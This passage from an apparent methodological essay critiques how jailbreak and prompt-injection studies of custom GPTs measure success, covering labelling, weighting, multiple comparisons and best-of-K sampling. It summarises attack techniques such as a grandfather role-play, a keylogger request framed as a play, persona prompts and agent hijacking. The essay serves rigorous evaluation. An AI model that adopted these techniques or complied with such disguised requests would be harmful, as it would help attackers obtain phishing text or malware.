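Weighting also reduces precision. Each of the 200 GPTs from "None" now represents 33 GPTs, while a Lifestyle GPT represents only itself. A standard approximation for unequal weights divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares, which gives an effective sample of about 730 GPTs and a design effect of about 6.4. If the 400 were random samples of their categories, the 95% interval for social engineering would run from about 59% to 66%.

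But they weren't random samples. In "None", the 100 most popular and 50 least popular GPTs represent only themselves, and the 50 random ones represent the remaining 6,487. In all, 112 of the 200 wrote the social engineering message. We can't tell from the total how many of the 112 were among the random 50. It could be anywhere from none to all 50. The last column of the table gives the results for the lowest and highest possible numbers in both categories. These extremes are unlikely, and they leave out sampling error, but they show how little we can learn about 71.5% of the sample from the published totals.

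Popularity seems to matter in at least one case. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that the piracy question worked on 37 of the 50 least popular GPTs in "Other" (74%). It worked on 107 of the 200 overall, so it must have worked on 70 of the other 150 (47%). In the simple weighted estimate, all 200 count as typical, so the most and least popular GPTs have too much influence. The researchers chart their results by popularity tier, and reading the bars for the random 50 would narrow the ranges in the table. But 50 is a small sample. If 28 of them complied, the Wilson interval for the GPTs they represent would still run from 42% to 69%.

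The sample is even less suited to measuring what users encounter. Its GPTs had about 18 million conversations, 3 million of them with just two Productivity GPTs. By the same approximation, weighting each GPT by its conversations would reduce the effective sample size to at most 65.

### What a label of 1 means

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. Ogundoyin and colleagues define a vulnerable GPT as one whose response falls within the set of responses corresponding to jailbreak prompts. This means only that the attack worked, and it doesn't specify how to determine that. They don't state a rubric or identify the judge, which could have been a person, a keyword search or a language model. They also don't report checking the labels against a second judge.

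Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs for compliance with OpenAI's policies and compared their automatic judge with a manually labelled ground truth. Without a similar comparison, the sensitivity and specificity of the Macquarie labels are unknown, so nobody can correct for their errors. The weighted success rate for social engineering, for example, was 62.9%. If the judge caught every success but labelled a fifth of the failures as successes, the true rate would be 54%. If it made no false positives but missed a fifth of the successes, the true rate would be 79%.

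The choice of criterion could matter even more than the judge's mistakes, because several of the messages don't clearly test what their names suggest.

The DEN message tells the GPT to adopt an unrestricted persona and confirm with a set phrase. A success shows that the GPT will recite the phrase. Because the message contains no harmful request, it doesn't test whether the GPT would then write something it normally refuses.

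The role-play has a similar problem. Its prompt casts the GPT as a late grandfather who used to tell soothing stories about making explosives, and ends with a sleepy greeting. A GPT could answer with a gentle bedtime story that contains no chemistry. This would be a failed attack under the criterion that Shen and colleagues used, which required an answer to the forbidden question, but a success if the judge only looked for the persona. The published 96.51% is much easier to believe under the looser criterion, but Ogundoyin and colleagues interpret it as evidence that attackers can obtain illegal instructions.

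Their "reverse psychology" message asks which piracy websites the user should avoid. The researchers regard any list as prohibited content obtained by a trick. But someone worried about malware might sincerely ask the same question, and a list of risky sites is a reasonable answer, though it could also help someone find pirated software. A GPT therefore gets a label of 1 whether it was tricked or gave ordinary safety advice.

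The phishing message asks for an email that appears to come from a named bank, reports a security breach and tells the recipient to log in through a link. The result would be close to real phishing, since a criminal could use it with little editing. But a bank's communications staff or a company running a phishing drill might want the same text, and the request doesn't mention a victim. The social engineering message is more explicit and fits its label best, because it describes an attacker who studies a person online and lures them to a fake company login page. Both messages are plain requests that use no jailbreak technique, so they test whether a GPT will help with a dubious task.

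Ogundoyin and colleagues at least report a comparison for the keystroke recorder. The GPTs refused a direct request for the code but often supplied it when the request came as dialogue in a play about hackers. This suggests the disguise made the difference, although the researchers don't report how many GPTs received the direct request. The harm is harder to judge because short keystroke loggers also have legitimate uses and the researchers don't report whether the code worked.

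A label of 0 is ambiguous too. An image-generation GPT that declines to write code may be keeping to its purpose, but the study would count the refusal as resistance to attack.

The researchers sent the same seven messages to eight of OpenAI's base models and recorded every one as resisting both the phishing and the social engineering request. Among the tested custom GPTs, 91% complied with the phishing request and 80% with the social engineering request. Customisation may have weakened the models this much, but the gap could also appear if the custom GPTs were running on different model versions or if the judge applied a different standard to them. The published labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, which is another reason to want the transcripts.

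### "Over 95%"

The headline depends on a definition of adequate protection that Ogundoyin and colleagues never give. They do publish how many GPTs in the seven named categories failed certain numbers of tests. These counts use a denominator of 4,248, because they leave out "None" and "Other" altogether. Each possible definition gives a different headline:

| If "inadequate protection" means | GPTs, of 4,248 | Share |
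|---|---|---|
| Failing at least one test | 4,228 | 99.5% |
| Failing at least two | 4,173 | 98.2% |
| Failing at least six | 1,437 | 33.8% |
| Failing all seven | 105 | 2.5% |

"Over 95%" is true under either of the first two definitions, but so is "over 98%". The researchers come closest to explaining their figure when they say that around 5% of the GPTs "consistently resisted multiple attack vectors". If "multiple" means two or more, the counts contradict this, since 2,811 of the 4,248 GPTs (66%) resisted at least two of the seven messages. That high share is unsurprising, because the DEN message by itself failed against 94% of the GPTs. A cut-off at three failures might produce a figure just over 95%, but the researchers don't describe such a cut-off.

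Any such cut-off also treats the seven messages as equally serious. A GPT that reveals its harmless instructions and lists some websites to avoid fails two tests, the same number as one that writes a phishing email and a working keystroke recorder. System prompt leakage is one of the two most common failures, and OWASP points out that a leaked prompt is often harmless in itself.

Several other figures are inconsistent within the paper. The abstract gives the leakage rate as 92.20%, while the results section gives 92.90%, which matches the counts. Ogundoyin's (2025) public description of the released dataset repeats the lower figure. The introduction states that 31.36% of GPTs failed all seven tests. In the detailed results, 31.36% failed six (1,332 of 4,248) and 2.47% failed all seven, so the introduction overstates the rate of total failure by a factor of more than 12. For the piracy question,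 the researchers report both an average success rate of 53.14% and an overall rate of 51.38%. The first is the unweighted average of the nine category rates, so a category of 192 image generators counts as much as one of 947 Lifestyle GPTs.

The introduction also assigns some percentages to the wrong category or attack. For example, it gives 93.76% as the social engineering rate for Lifestyle GPTs, but that is the rate for Productivity GPTs. Peer review did not catch these errors, and all of them remain in *Unsafe by Design?*. They don't change the underlying counts, but anyone quoting the study should take numbers from the results section and check them against the counts.

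### The lower-bound argument

Ogundoyin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample covers only part of the store and could over- or under-represent particular weaknesses. They still argue that their findings are a conservative estimate of how common weaknesses are across OpenAI's ecosystem, and a lower bound.

A small sample puts a lower bound on the number of GPTs in the store that leak their prompts, but not on the percentage. If 4,318 GPTs in the sample leak, then at least 4,318 in the store do. The percentage for the whole store also depends on the untested GPTs. If a smaller share of those leak, the true percentage is lower than the published one.

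A better argument for a lower bound is that each GPT apparently received each message only once. A more persistent attacker, such as Wei and colleagues, who refined their requests, would probably break a larger share. But the argument holds only if the judge made few false positives and the tested GPTs resemble the rest.

The second condition fails on the researchers' own data. Their figure for social engineering is 80.08%, but weighting each category properly gives 62.9% for the 14,904 GPTs. A figure that is probably too high for the sample can hardly be a lower bound for the whole store. The researchers also suggest that GPTs built on newer base models may be more resistant, which would make the store's true rates lower than those of a sample that ends in January 2024.

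If the labels are right, at least 29.0% of the 14,904 GPTs would have leaked their system prompts and at least 25.0% would have written the social engineering message. Both figures would be exact if every GPT outside the 4,648 had resisted.

### Results that hold up

The strongest results concern the seven named categories. Ogundoyin and colleagues included every randomly selected GPT in these categories that still opened, so they have a random sample of the surviving Beetrove GPTs there. The judge labelled 3,947 of the 4,248 GPTs (92.9%) as leaking, with a Wilson interval of 92.1% to 93.6%. The interval is somewhat too narrow because some developers published many GPTs. The named categories also make up only 28% of Beetrove.

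Judge error could mean that the true leak rate is lower than this figure, though still high. As in the study by Wei and colleagues, the judge could have counted a reply that only repeated the attack message as a leak. If it had wrongly counted half of the non-leaking responses as leaks, the true rate in the named categories would be about 86%.

For the whole sample, leakage would be 78% under the least favourable selection of the 400. Assuming the same careless judge as well would lower it to 56%, and sampling error in the two random groups of 50 could lower it further. The other leakage studies make it implausible that all these errors occurred together, particularly the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found 87.4% leakage with a single direct request. It is therefore safe to conclude that a large majority of early custom GPTs would reveal their instructions to anyone who asked.

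The finding that the DEN message rarely succeeded also holds, since its success rate is at most 26% under any arrangement of the published totals. Phishing and role-play stay above 75% under every arrangement, but the meaning of those two figures depends on a criterion that the researchers haven't published. For social engineering, malware code and the piracy list, the totals don't establish whether most of the 14,904 GPTs complied.

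## Which differences between applications the same data can support

Ogundoyin and colleagues also conclude from their tests that some categories of GPT are more vulnerable than others, that less popular GPTs are more vulnerable than popular ones, and that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than OpenAI's base models. They give percentages for each claim but no hypothesis tests. Omitting such tests is common in the field. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse how often attacks succeeded.

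Chouldechova and colleagues treat such comparisons as inferential claims, which need at least a significance test and two estimands that are worth comparing. The three claims need different tests, and the data support them to very different degrees. The calculations here are reconstructed from the published counts and percentages, assuming the labels are correct.

### Programming GPTs and image generators

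The largest gap between categories concerns the keystroke recorder, or keylogger. The code came from 339 of 384 Programming GPTs (88.3%) but only 75 of 192 DALL·E GPTs (39.1%). A two-proportion test starts by supposing that both categories have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is the pooled share $\hat{p}$, which is 414 of 576, or 71.9%. The test then divides the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

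$$z = \frac{\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.492}{0.0397} = 12.4$$

If the true rates were equal, $z$ would fall outside ±1.96 in 5% of samples. The p-value is the probability, under the same assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and here it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

An interval is more useful because it gives the size of the difference. It no longer assumes equal rates, so each category contributes its own variance:

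$$0.492 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.883 \times 0.117}{384} + \frac{0.391 \times 0.609}{192}} = 0.492 \pm 0.076$$

The difference is therefore between 41.6 and 56.8 percentage points. These two categories have the highest and lowest rates of the seven named ones, and choosing the extremes after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. Allowing for all 21 pairs widens the interval to between 37 and 61 points, which is still large. The gap may only reflect a tendency of image generators to refuse tasks outside their purpose.

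### What 189 cells do to chance findings

Seven attacks, nine categories and three popularity tiers make 189 cells. If someone tested whether each cell differs from the other GPTs that received the same message, using a threshold of 0.05, about nine cells (189 × 0.05 = 9.45) would look significant even if no real differences existed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸⁹, or 99.99%.

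A set of tests that share data is somewhat less likely to produce a false alarm than the same number of independent tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the two-model methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) to several models. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed "significantly" in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests.

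The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 189 tests the threshold becomes 0.00026, and the keylogger result passes easily. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the chance of making any false finding to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/189, the second with 0.05/188 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

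A looser correction, for the false discovery rate, aims to keep the expected share of false findings among all findings below 5%. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of $M$ p-values is at most $0.05k/M$, then accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

The piracy question shows how much the choice matters. Among the seven named categories, 12 of the 21 pairs have a p-value below 0.05:

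| Rank | Pair of categories | p-value | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Lifestyle and each other category except DALL·E | below 0.0000001 | 0.0024 to 0.0029 | 0.0024 to 0.0119 |
| 6 | Lifestyle and DALL·E | 0.0034 | 0.0031 | 0.0143 |
| 7 | Writing and Research & Analysis | 0.0059 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 8 | Writing and DALL·E | 0.0062 | 0.0036 | 0.0190 |
| 9–12 | Four other pairs | 0.031 to 0.044 | 0.0038 to 0.0050 | 0.0214 to 0.0286 |

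Five differences are significant under Holm's method and eight under the false-discovery method. Both sets of results support the claim that Lifestyle GPTs supplied the list less often than GPTs in most other categories. Researchers who want to warn users about particular categories should probably use Holm's method, while those looking for differences to investigate further can use the false-discovery method and tolerate a few false ones.

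For system prompt leakage, five of the 21 pairs have p-values below 0.05, but none does after either correction. A chi-squared test of whether the seven rates differ at all gives a p-value of 0.031. The categories may well differ slightly, but the data aren't sufficient to determine which ones do.

Results near the significance threshold also depend on the statistical method. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three fell just short of significance when he used a different but equally defensible statistical model.

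### Less popular GPTs

For the popularity claim, the researchers scored GPTs on their conversations, ratings and reviews, and divided each named category into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. They summarise the success rates as ranges of 0.63% to 99.25% in the top tier, 2.11% to 99.13% in the middle and 1.87% to 98.19% at the bottom.

Popularity could still matter despite this near-total overlap, because each range combines attacks that rarely work with attacks that nearly always do. Suppose three attacks succeed against 5%, 40% and 80% of popular GPTs and against 10%, 50% and 90% of unpopular ones. The ranges overlap almost completely, even though every attack succeeds more often against unpopular GPTs. The ends of a range can also depend on very few GPTs. The 0.63% probably represents 2 of about 320 Education GPTs, and one more success would have raised it to 0.94%.

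The researchers also cite individual tiers, noting that the piracy question worked on 68.90% of the least popular Writing GPTs, which fits 113 of 164. Subtracting these from the category's total leaves 164 of 301 (54.5%) for the more popular ones. The 14-point difference has a p-value of 0.0025, which is suggestive but does not meet the Bonferroni threshold for 189 cells. They also cite the 82.76% of the least popular Research & Analysis GPTs that wrote malware code. That fits 168 of 203, compared with 303 of 375 (80.8%) for the rest of the category. The p-value for this difference is 0.56, so it is no evidence for the claim.

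A better approach is to test the whole pattern at once. The Cochran–Armitage trend test gives the tiers scores of 0, 1 and 2 and checks whether the success rate rises or falls with the score. It is good at detecting a steady trend but can miss a hump, and the researchers say that the middle tier was often the most vulnerable. Logistic regression is more flexible:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{category}} + \beta \times \text{popularity}$$

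Here $p$ is a GPT's chance of failing, and each category has its own baseline $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is negative, the odds of failure fall as popularity rises. The regression can use the popularity score directly, so it doesn't put a GPT at the 34th percentile in a different group from one at the 36th. Adding a squared term would let it capture odds of failure that rise and then fall as popularity increases.

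The category terms are necessary because the selection from "Other" and "None" contains twice as many of the most popular GPTs as of the least popular, and these two categories had low rates for the social engineering message. Even if popularity had no effect within any category, pooling all nine categories would give 79.2% for the top tier and 80.7% for the bottom, so unpopular GPTs would look slightly more vulnerable because of the selection alone. The researchers say they have released their evaluation data, so anyone should be able to fit this regression.

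### One attempt on each base model

The third claim compares the custom GPTs with eight of OpenAI's own models. As far as the paper shows, each model received each message once.

| Message | Base models that failed, of 8 | Custom GPTs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 92.9% |
| Role-play | 4 | 96.5% |
| Piracy list | 4 | 51.4% |
| DEN persona | 1 | 6.0% |
| Phishing email | 0 | 91.2% |
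| Social engineering message | 0 | 80.1% |
| Malware code | 2 | 69.5% |

The researchers mark a model that refused once as "non-vulnerable", but one refusal reveals very little about that model. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

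For a single attempt the bound is 95%. A model that writes the phishing email nine times out of ten has a one-in-ten chance of refusing on that attempt and appearing in the table as secure.

For larger $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred refusals in a row put the success rate below about 3%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

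The eight models together provide more information. If they respond independently, eight refusals put the attack's average success rate against them below 31%, whereas 91% of custom GPTs wrote the phishing email. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, and so is the difference on social engineering. On the piracy list and DEN, the base models did no better than the custom GPTs. The leakage comparison is unfair because a base model has no developer instructions to reveal.

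Even a real difference between custom GPTs and base models wouldn't show that customisation caused it, because the custom GPTs date from November 2023 to January 2024 and most of the eight base models are newer. When the researchers asked 135 of the most and least resistant GPTs which model they ran on, 124 named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo and 11 declined to answer. These self-reports are unreliable, but if they are right, the only close match among the eight is ChatGPT-4, which failed three of the seven tests, more than any other base model.

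OpenAI also changes the model that an existing GPT runs on. By December 2025, Wu, Wu and Zheng listed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as the models behind GPTs. A fair comparison has to test the same model version on the same date, with and without the developer's customisation.

It should also be paired. Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests to a custom GPT and the same 100 to its base model:

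| | Base model complies | Base model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT complies | 30 | 16 |
| Custom GPT refuses | 4 | 50 |

The 80 requests that both handled in the same way can't show which is weaker. McNemar's test uses only the other 20. If customisation made no difference, they should split about evenly:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(16-4)^2}{16+4} = 7.2$$

The p-value is 0.007, or 0.012 with an exact version of the test, which suits small counts better. An unpaired test comparing 46% with 34% would give 0.08. Miller also recommends paired analysis for any two models that answer the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so analysing the difference on each question removes the variation they share. Ranking the seven attacks in the Macquarie study also requires a paired test, because the same GPTs received all seven messages.

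### GPTs that share a developer or a base model

The tests on the custom GPTs treat them as independent, although GPTs from one developer may share protective instructions and different developers may copy the same template. If each developer has $m$ GPTs in the sample, and the results of two GPTs from the same developer have correlation $\rho$, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The variance doubles, so 4,248 GPTs provide as much information as 2,124 independent ones, and every interval is 1.41 times as wide. The interval for the keylogger difference becomes about 38 to 60 points, which still excludes zero. The p-value for the least popular Writing GPTs rises from 0.0025 to 0.03.

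The relevant $m$ is the average number of GPTs per developer in the sample, with each developer weighted by their number of GPTs. In a 5% sample, most developers with three GPTs will have one or none selected, but prolific developers have a large effect because of the weighting. If the ten most prolific developers in Beetrove each had 50 GPTs in the original 16,717 and every other GPT had a different developer, $m$ would be about 2.5. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because the researchers don't analyse their results by developer.

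If each result included the developer's name, researchers could estimate the correlation between results from the same developer instead of guessing it. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that estimates the correlation within groups from the data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered standard errors, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons.

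A shared base model is a harder problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared related models and found that results from the same training run were more strongly correlated than results from separate runs. If nearly all the custom GPTs run on one or two base models, that is too few to estimate how much results vary between base models. Testing more GPTs makes the estimates for those base models more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a new one.

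### One prompt for each attack

The researchers also used a single message for each attack. Their phishing result is the share of GPTs that wrote one particular email supposedly from Citibank. To call it the share that will write phishing emails, they have to generalise from one prompt to all the requests a criminal might make.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

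The keylogger request disguised as a play suggests that wording can matter a great deal. Machado and colleagues tested seven open models on 520 harmful prompts, adding or removing elements such as a safety instruction or a reply template, and found that even small changes could significantly alter the success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that researchers who report an attack's performance only at its best settings conceal how typical that performance is.

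Suppose a team draws $V$ prompts at random from all the phishing requests it cares about, and sends each of $N$ independent GPTs one of them, using every prompt equally often. The variance of the overall success rate then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{GPT}}}{N}$$

The first part reflects how much the success rate varies between prompts, and the second reflects how much GPTs vary in their response to the same prompt. Testing more GPTs with a single prompt reduces only the second part.

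For example, let the overall success rate be 80% and let prompts vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which prompts account for 0.01 and GPTs for the other 0.15. These are the margins of error for a 95% interval:

| Prompts | GPTs | Margin if prompts are ignored | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,248 | ±1.2 points | ±19.6 points |
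| 1 | 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | ±19.6 points |
| 25 | 4,248 | ±1.2 points | ±4.1 points |

Using 25 prompts on the same 4,248 GPTs requires no extra messages and cuts the margin by almost four-fifths.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed the same effect with automatic judges of chatbot answers. He calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one wording of its instructions, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around the result for one judge and one wording.

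A mixed-effects model can handle prompts and developers together:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + \beta x_i + d_{k(i)} + v_j + w_{c(i)j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that GPT $i$ fails on prompt $j$, and $x_i$ is a characteristic of the GPT, such as its category or popularity. All GPTs from the same developer share the term $d_{k(i)}$, all responses to the same prompt share $v_j$, and all responses to the same prompt from GPTs in the same category share $w_{c(i)j}$. The model treats these three terms as random draws and estimates how much each varies. If each GPT receives several prompts, the model also needs a term for the GPT. Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian framework of this kind for evaluations that group repetitions within questions and questions within subject areas.

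The category-by-prompt term matters for the keylogger comparison. Both categories received the same message, so anything about it that affected all GPTs equally cancels out of the difference. But a play about hackers that ends in Python code may suit Programming GPTs particularly well, and another disguise might narrow the gap. With only one prompt, no statistical model can separate a general difference between the categories from one specific to that prompt.

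The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats its first release as a study of the sources of variance, so that later releases can sample those sources more heavily. Its 24 seed prompts were the smallest sample in the process, and MLCommons plans to add more.

### Choosing the sample size

All of this can go into planning a study. Suppose a team wants to know whether popular and unpopular GPTs differ by 5 points on one message, say 75% against 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false finding and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Miller derives a general formula for comparing two models, and the version for two independent groups of GPTs is

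$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}091$$

for each group. A design effect of 2 raises this to about 2,200. If the comparison is one of 189 and the team applies the Bonferroni correction, it needs about 5,600 in each group, more than the entire Macquarie analysis. With only 50 GPTs in each of two tiers, as in the random and least popular groups from "None", and rates near 50%, the true difference would have to be about 28 points for a team to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without the correction.

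A claim about phishing requests in general depends first on the number of prompts. To estimate the success rate to within 5 points, the standard error must be at most 2.55 points. If the success rate varies between prompts by 10 points, as before, the team needs at least 16 prompts, even with unlimited GPTs. With 25 prompts and a design effect of 2, about 1,200 GPTs are enough, or 48 per prompt. The 10-point figure is an assumption, so the team should first run a pilot with several prompts to estimate it. If the true figure is 20 points, the team will need at least 62 prompts.

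## Comparing jailbreak methods that were given different numbers of attempts

The number of attempts can distort a comparison between attacks, just as the choice of prompts can. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two percentages measure different things.

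GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model comply. Huang and colleagues generated one response with the final string. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings used to generate the response. A model normally picks each token at random, favoring likely ones, and settings such as the temperature control how often it picks an unlikely one. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success.

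### 392 responses against one

Both percentages are shares of requests (attack goals), but GCG's is one-shot success and Generation Exploitation's is any-of-392 success. Let $P$ be a request drawn at random from the harmful requests of interest, $L(P;\phi)$ the model's response under settings $\phi$, and $J$ the judge's label, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The two estimands are

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}} = \Pr\left[J\big(L(\tau_{500}(P);\phi_0)\big) = 1\right]$$

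$$\alpha_{\text{GE}} = \Pr\left[\max_{\phi}\,\max_{k \le 8} J\big(L(P;\phi)_k\big) = 1\right]$$

where $\tau_{500}(P)$ is the request with GCG's final string, $\phi_0$ is a single fixed setting and $k$ numbers the eight responses under each setting. The maximum is 1 if even one of the 392 responses succeeds. This version assumes that the judge looks at all the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that having the scoring model choose one first lowers the rate only modestly.

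If each response independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, as before, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. A method that fails 99 times out of 100 would look almost perfect.

A fairer comparison would generate a response from each of 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces as it runs, and count a success if any response worked. Alternatively, each method could get one response. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran Generation Exploitation's settings, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't prove that GCG is better, but they give no support to the claim that Generation Exploitation is better.

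Supporters of Generation Exploitation could reply that GCG's 500 steps also require computation. Equal numbers of responses do not mean equal amounts of computation, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Giving both methods the same computing time instead would be reasonable, but they would still need to be measured at a common budget.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that changing the budget can reverse a ranking. They tested two attacks on 50 requests to Vicuna, another open model. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites it. When DeepInception was given one response and rewriting up to 25, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When each was given up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The second test also used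 one search for rewriting instead of five separate ones, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

### Why the average probability isn't enough

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the attack succeeded because the unusual settings made the model less safe or because it had extra attempts. They sent the same 100 requests to the model under each of the 49 settings, collected 49 responses to each request, and then added two higher temperatures. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

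The two can diverge because one-shot success depends only on the average of the requests' success probabilities, while any-of-49 success also depends on how those probabilities are distributed. In this invented example, both settings have the same one-shot success:

| Setting | $p$ for 20 of the requests | $p$ for the other 80 | One-shot success | Any-of-49 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
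| High temperature | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20% | 93.5% |

At the low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a request doesn't help. At the high temperature, the first 20 requests work slightly less often, but the other 80 have a small chance of working each time, and 49 attempts at a request are usually enough. Chouldechova and colleagues also found in their data that as the temperature rose, success became less likely for many requests, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

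When requests have different probabilities of success, the any-of-$K$ rate is the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over all of them. For a given average $p$, this rate is highest when every request has the same probability and lowest when each request either always works or never does. Putting the average $p$ into the formula therefore overstates the effect of extra attempts, often by a lot. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions for five malicious tasks, such as sending a victim's files to a stranger. Average success rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, success after 25 attempts would be almost certain, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working.

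The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points for one model:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with $p$ = 4.7% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, because by then the easy cases have all been jailbroken and any new successes have to come from the hard ones.

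Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the hardest requests determine the rest of the curve. If the density of requests near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share that still hasn't succeeded after many attempts shrinks in proportion to $K^{-b}$. With $b = 0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. Each request still follows the simple formula. One model they examined, Llama 3 8B, departed from the power law because every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, leaving no group of very hard ones.

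Researchers who want to know the success rate after 100 attempts should probably measure it directly, because extrapolations from fewer attempts can be far off. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's unknown probability of success as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Such a model could be used to predict success after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. But a Beta distribution fitted to Opus 4.5's success rates after one and ten attempts predicts about 85% after 100, well above the measured 63%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports that success does not follow a clean power law.

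### Repeating the request as a baseline

Researchers often compare a jailbreak with a baseline in which they send each harmful request unmodified. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, 17 jailbreaks got about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline got one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 as well. They sent the same 160 requests to a Llama 2 chat model at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once without any jailbreak. (Their main text says they used the 7B version of the model, and their appendix says 13B.)

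The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88% on Llama 2 7B, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate. It still suggests that much of the success credited to clever prompting may have come from making 50 attempts.

The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of how many requests received harmful help. A temperature of 2.0 produces a lot of incoherent text, and a judge that occasionally mistakes nonsense for compliance has 50 chances to do so. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at 0.8, the default temperature in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. The model refused every one on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts per request the results depended on the judge:

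| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

Chouldechova and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' classifier, which gave the 80% figure here. But even the informal reading implies that repeated attempts alone got help with about 21 of the 50 requests.

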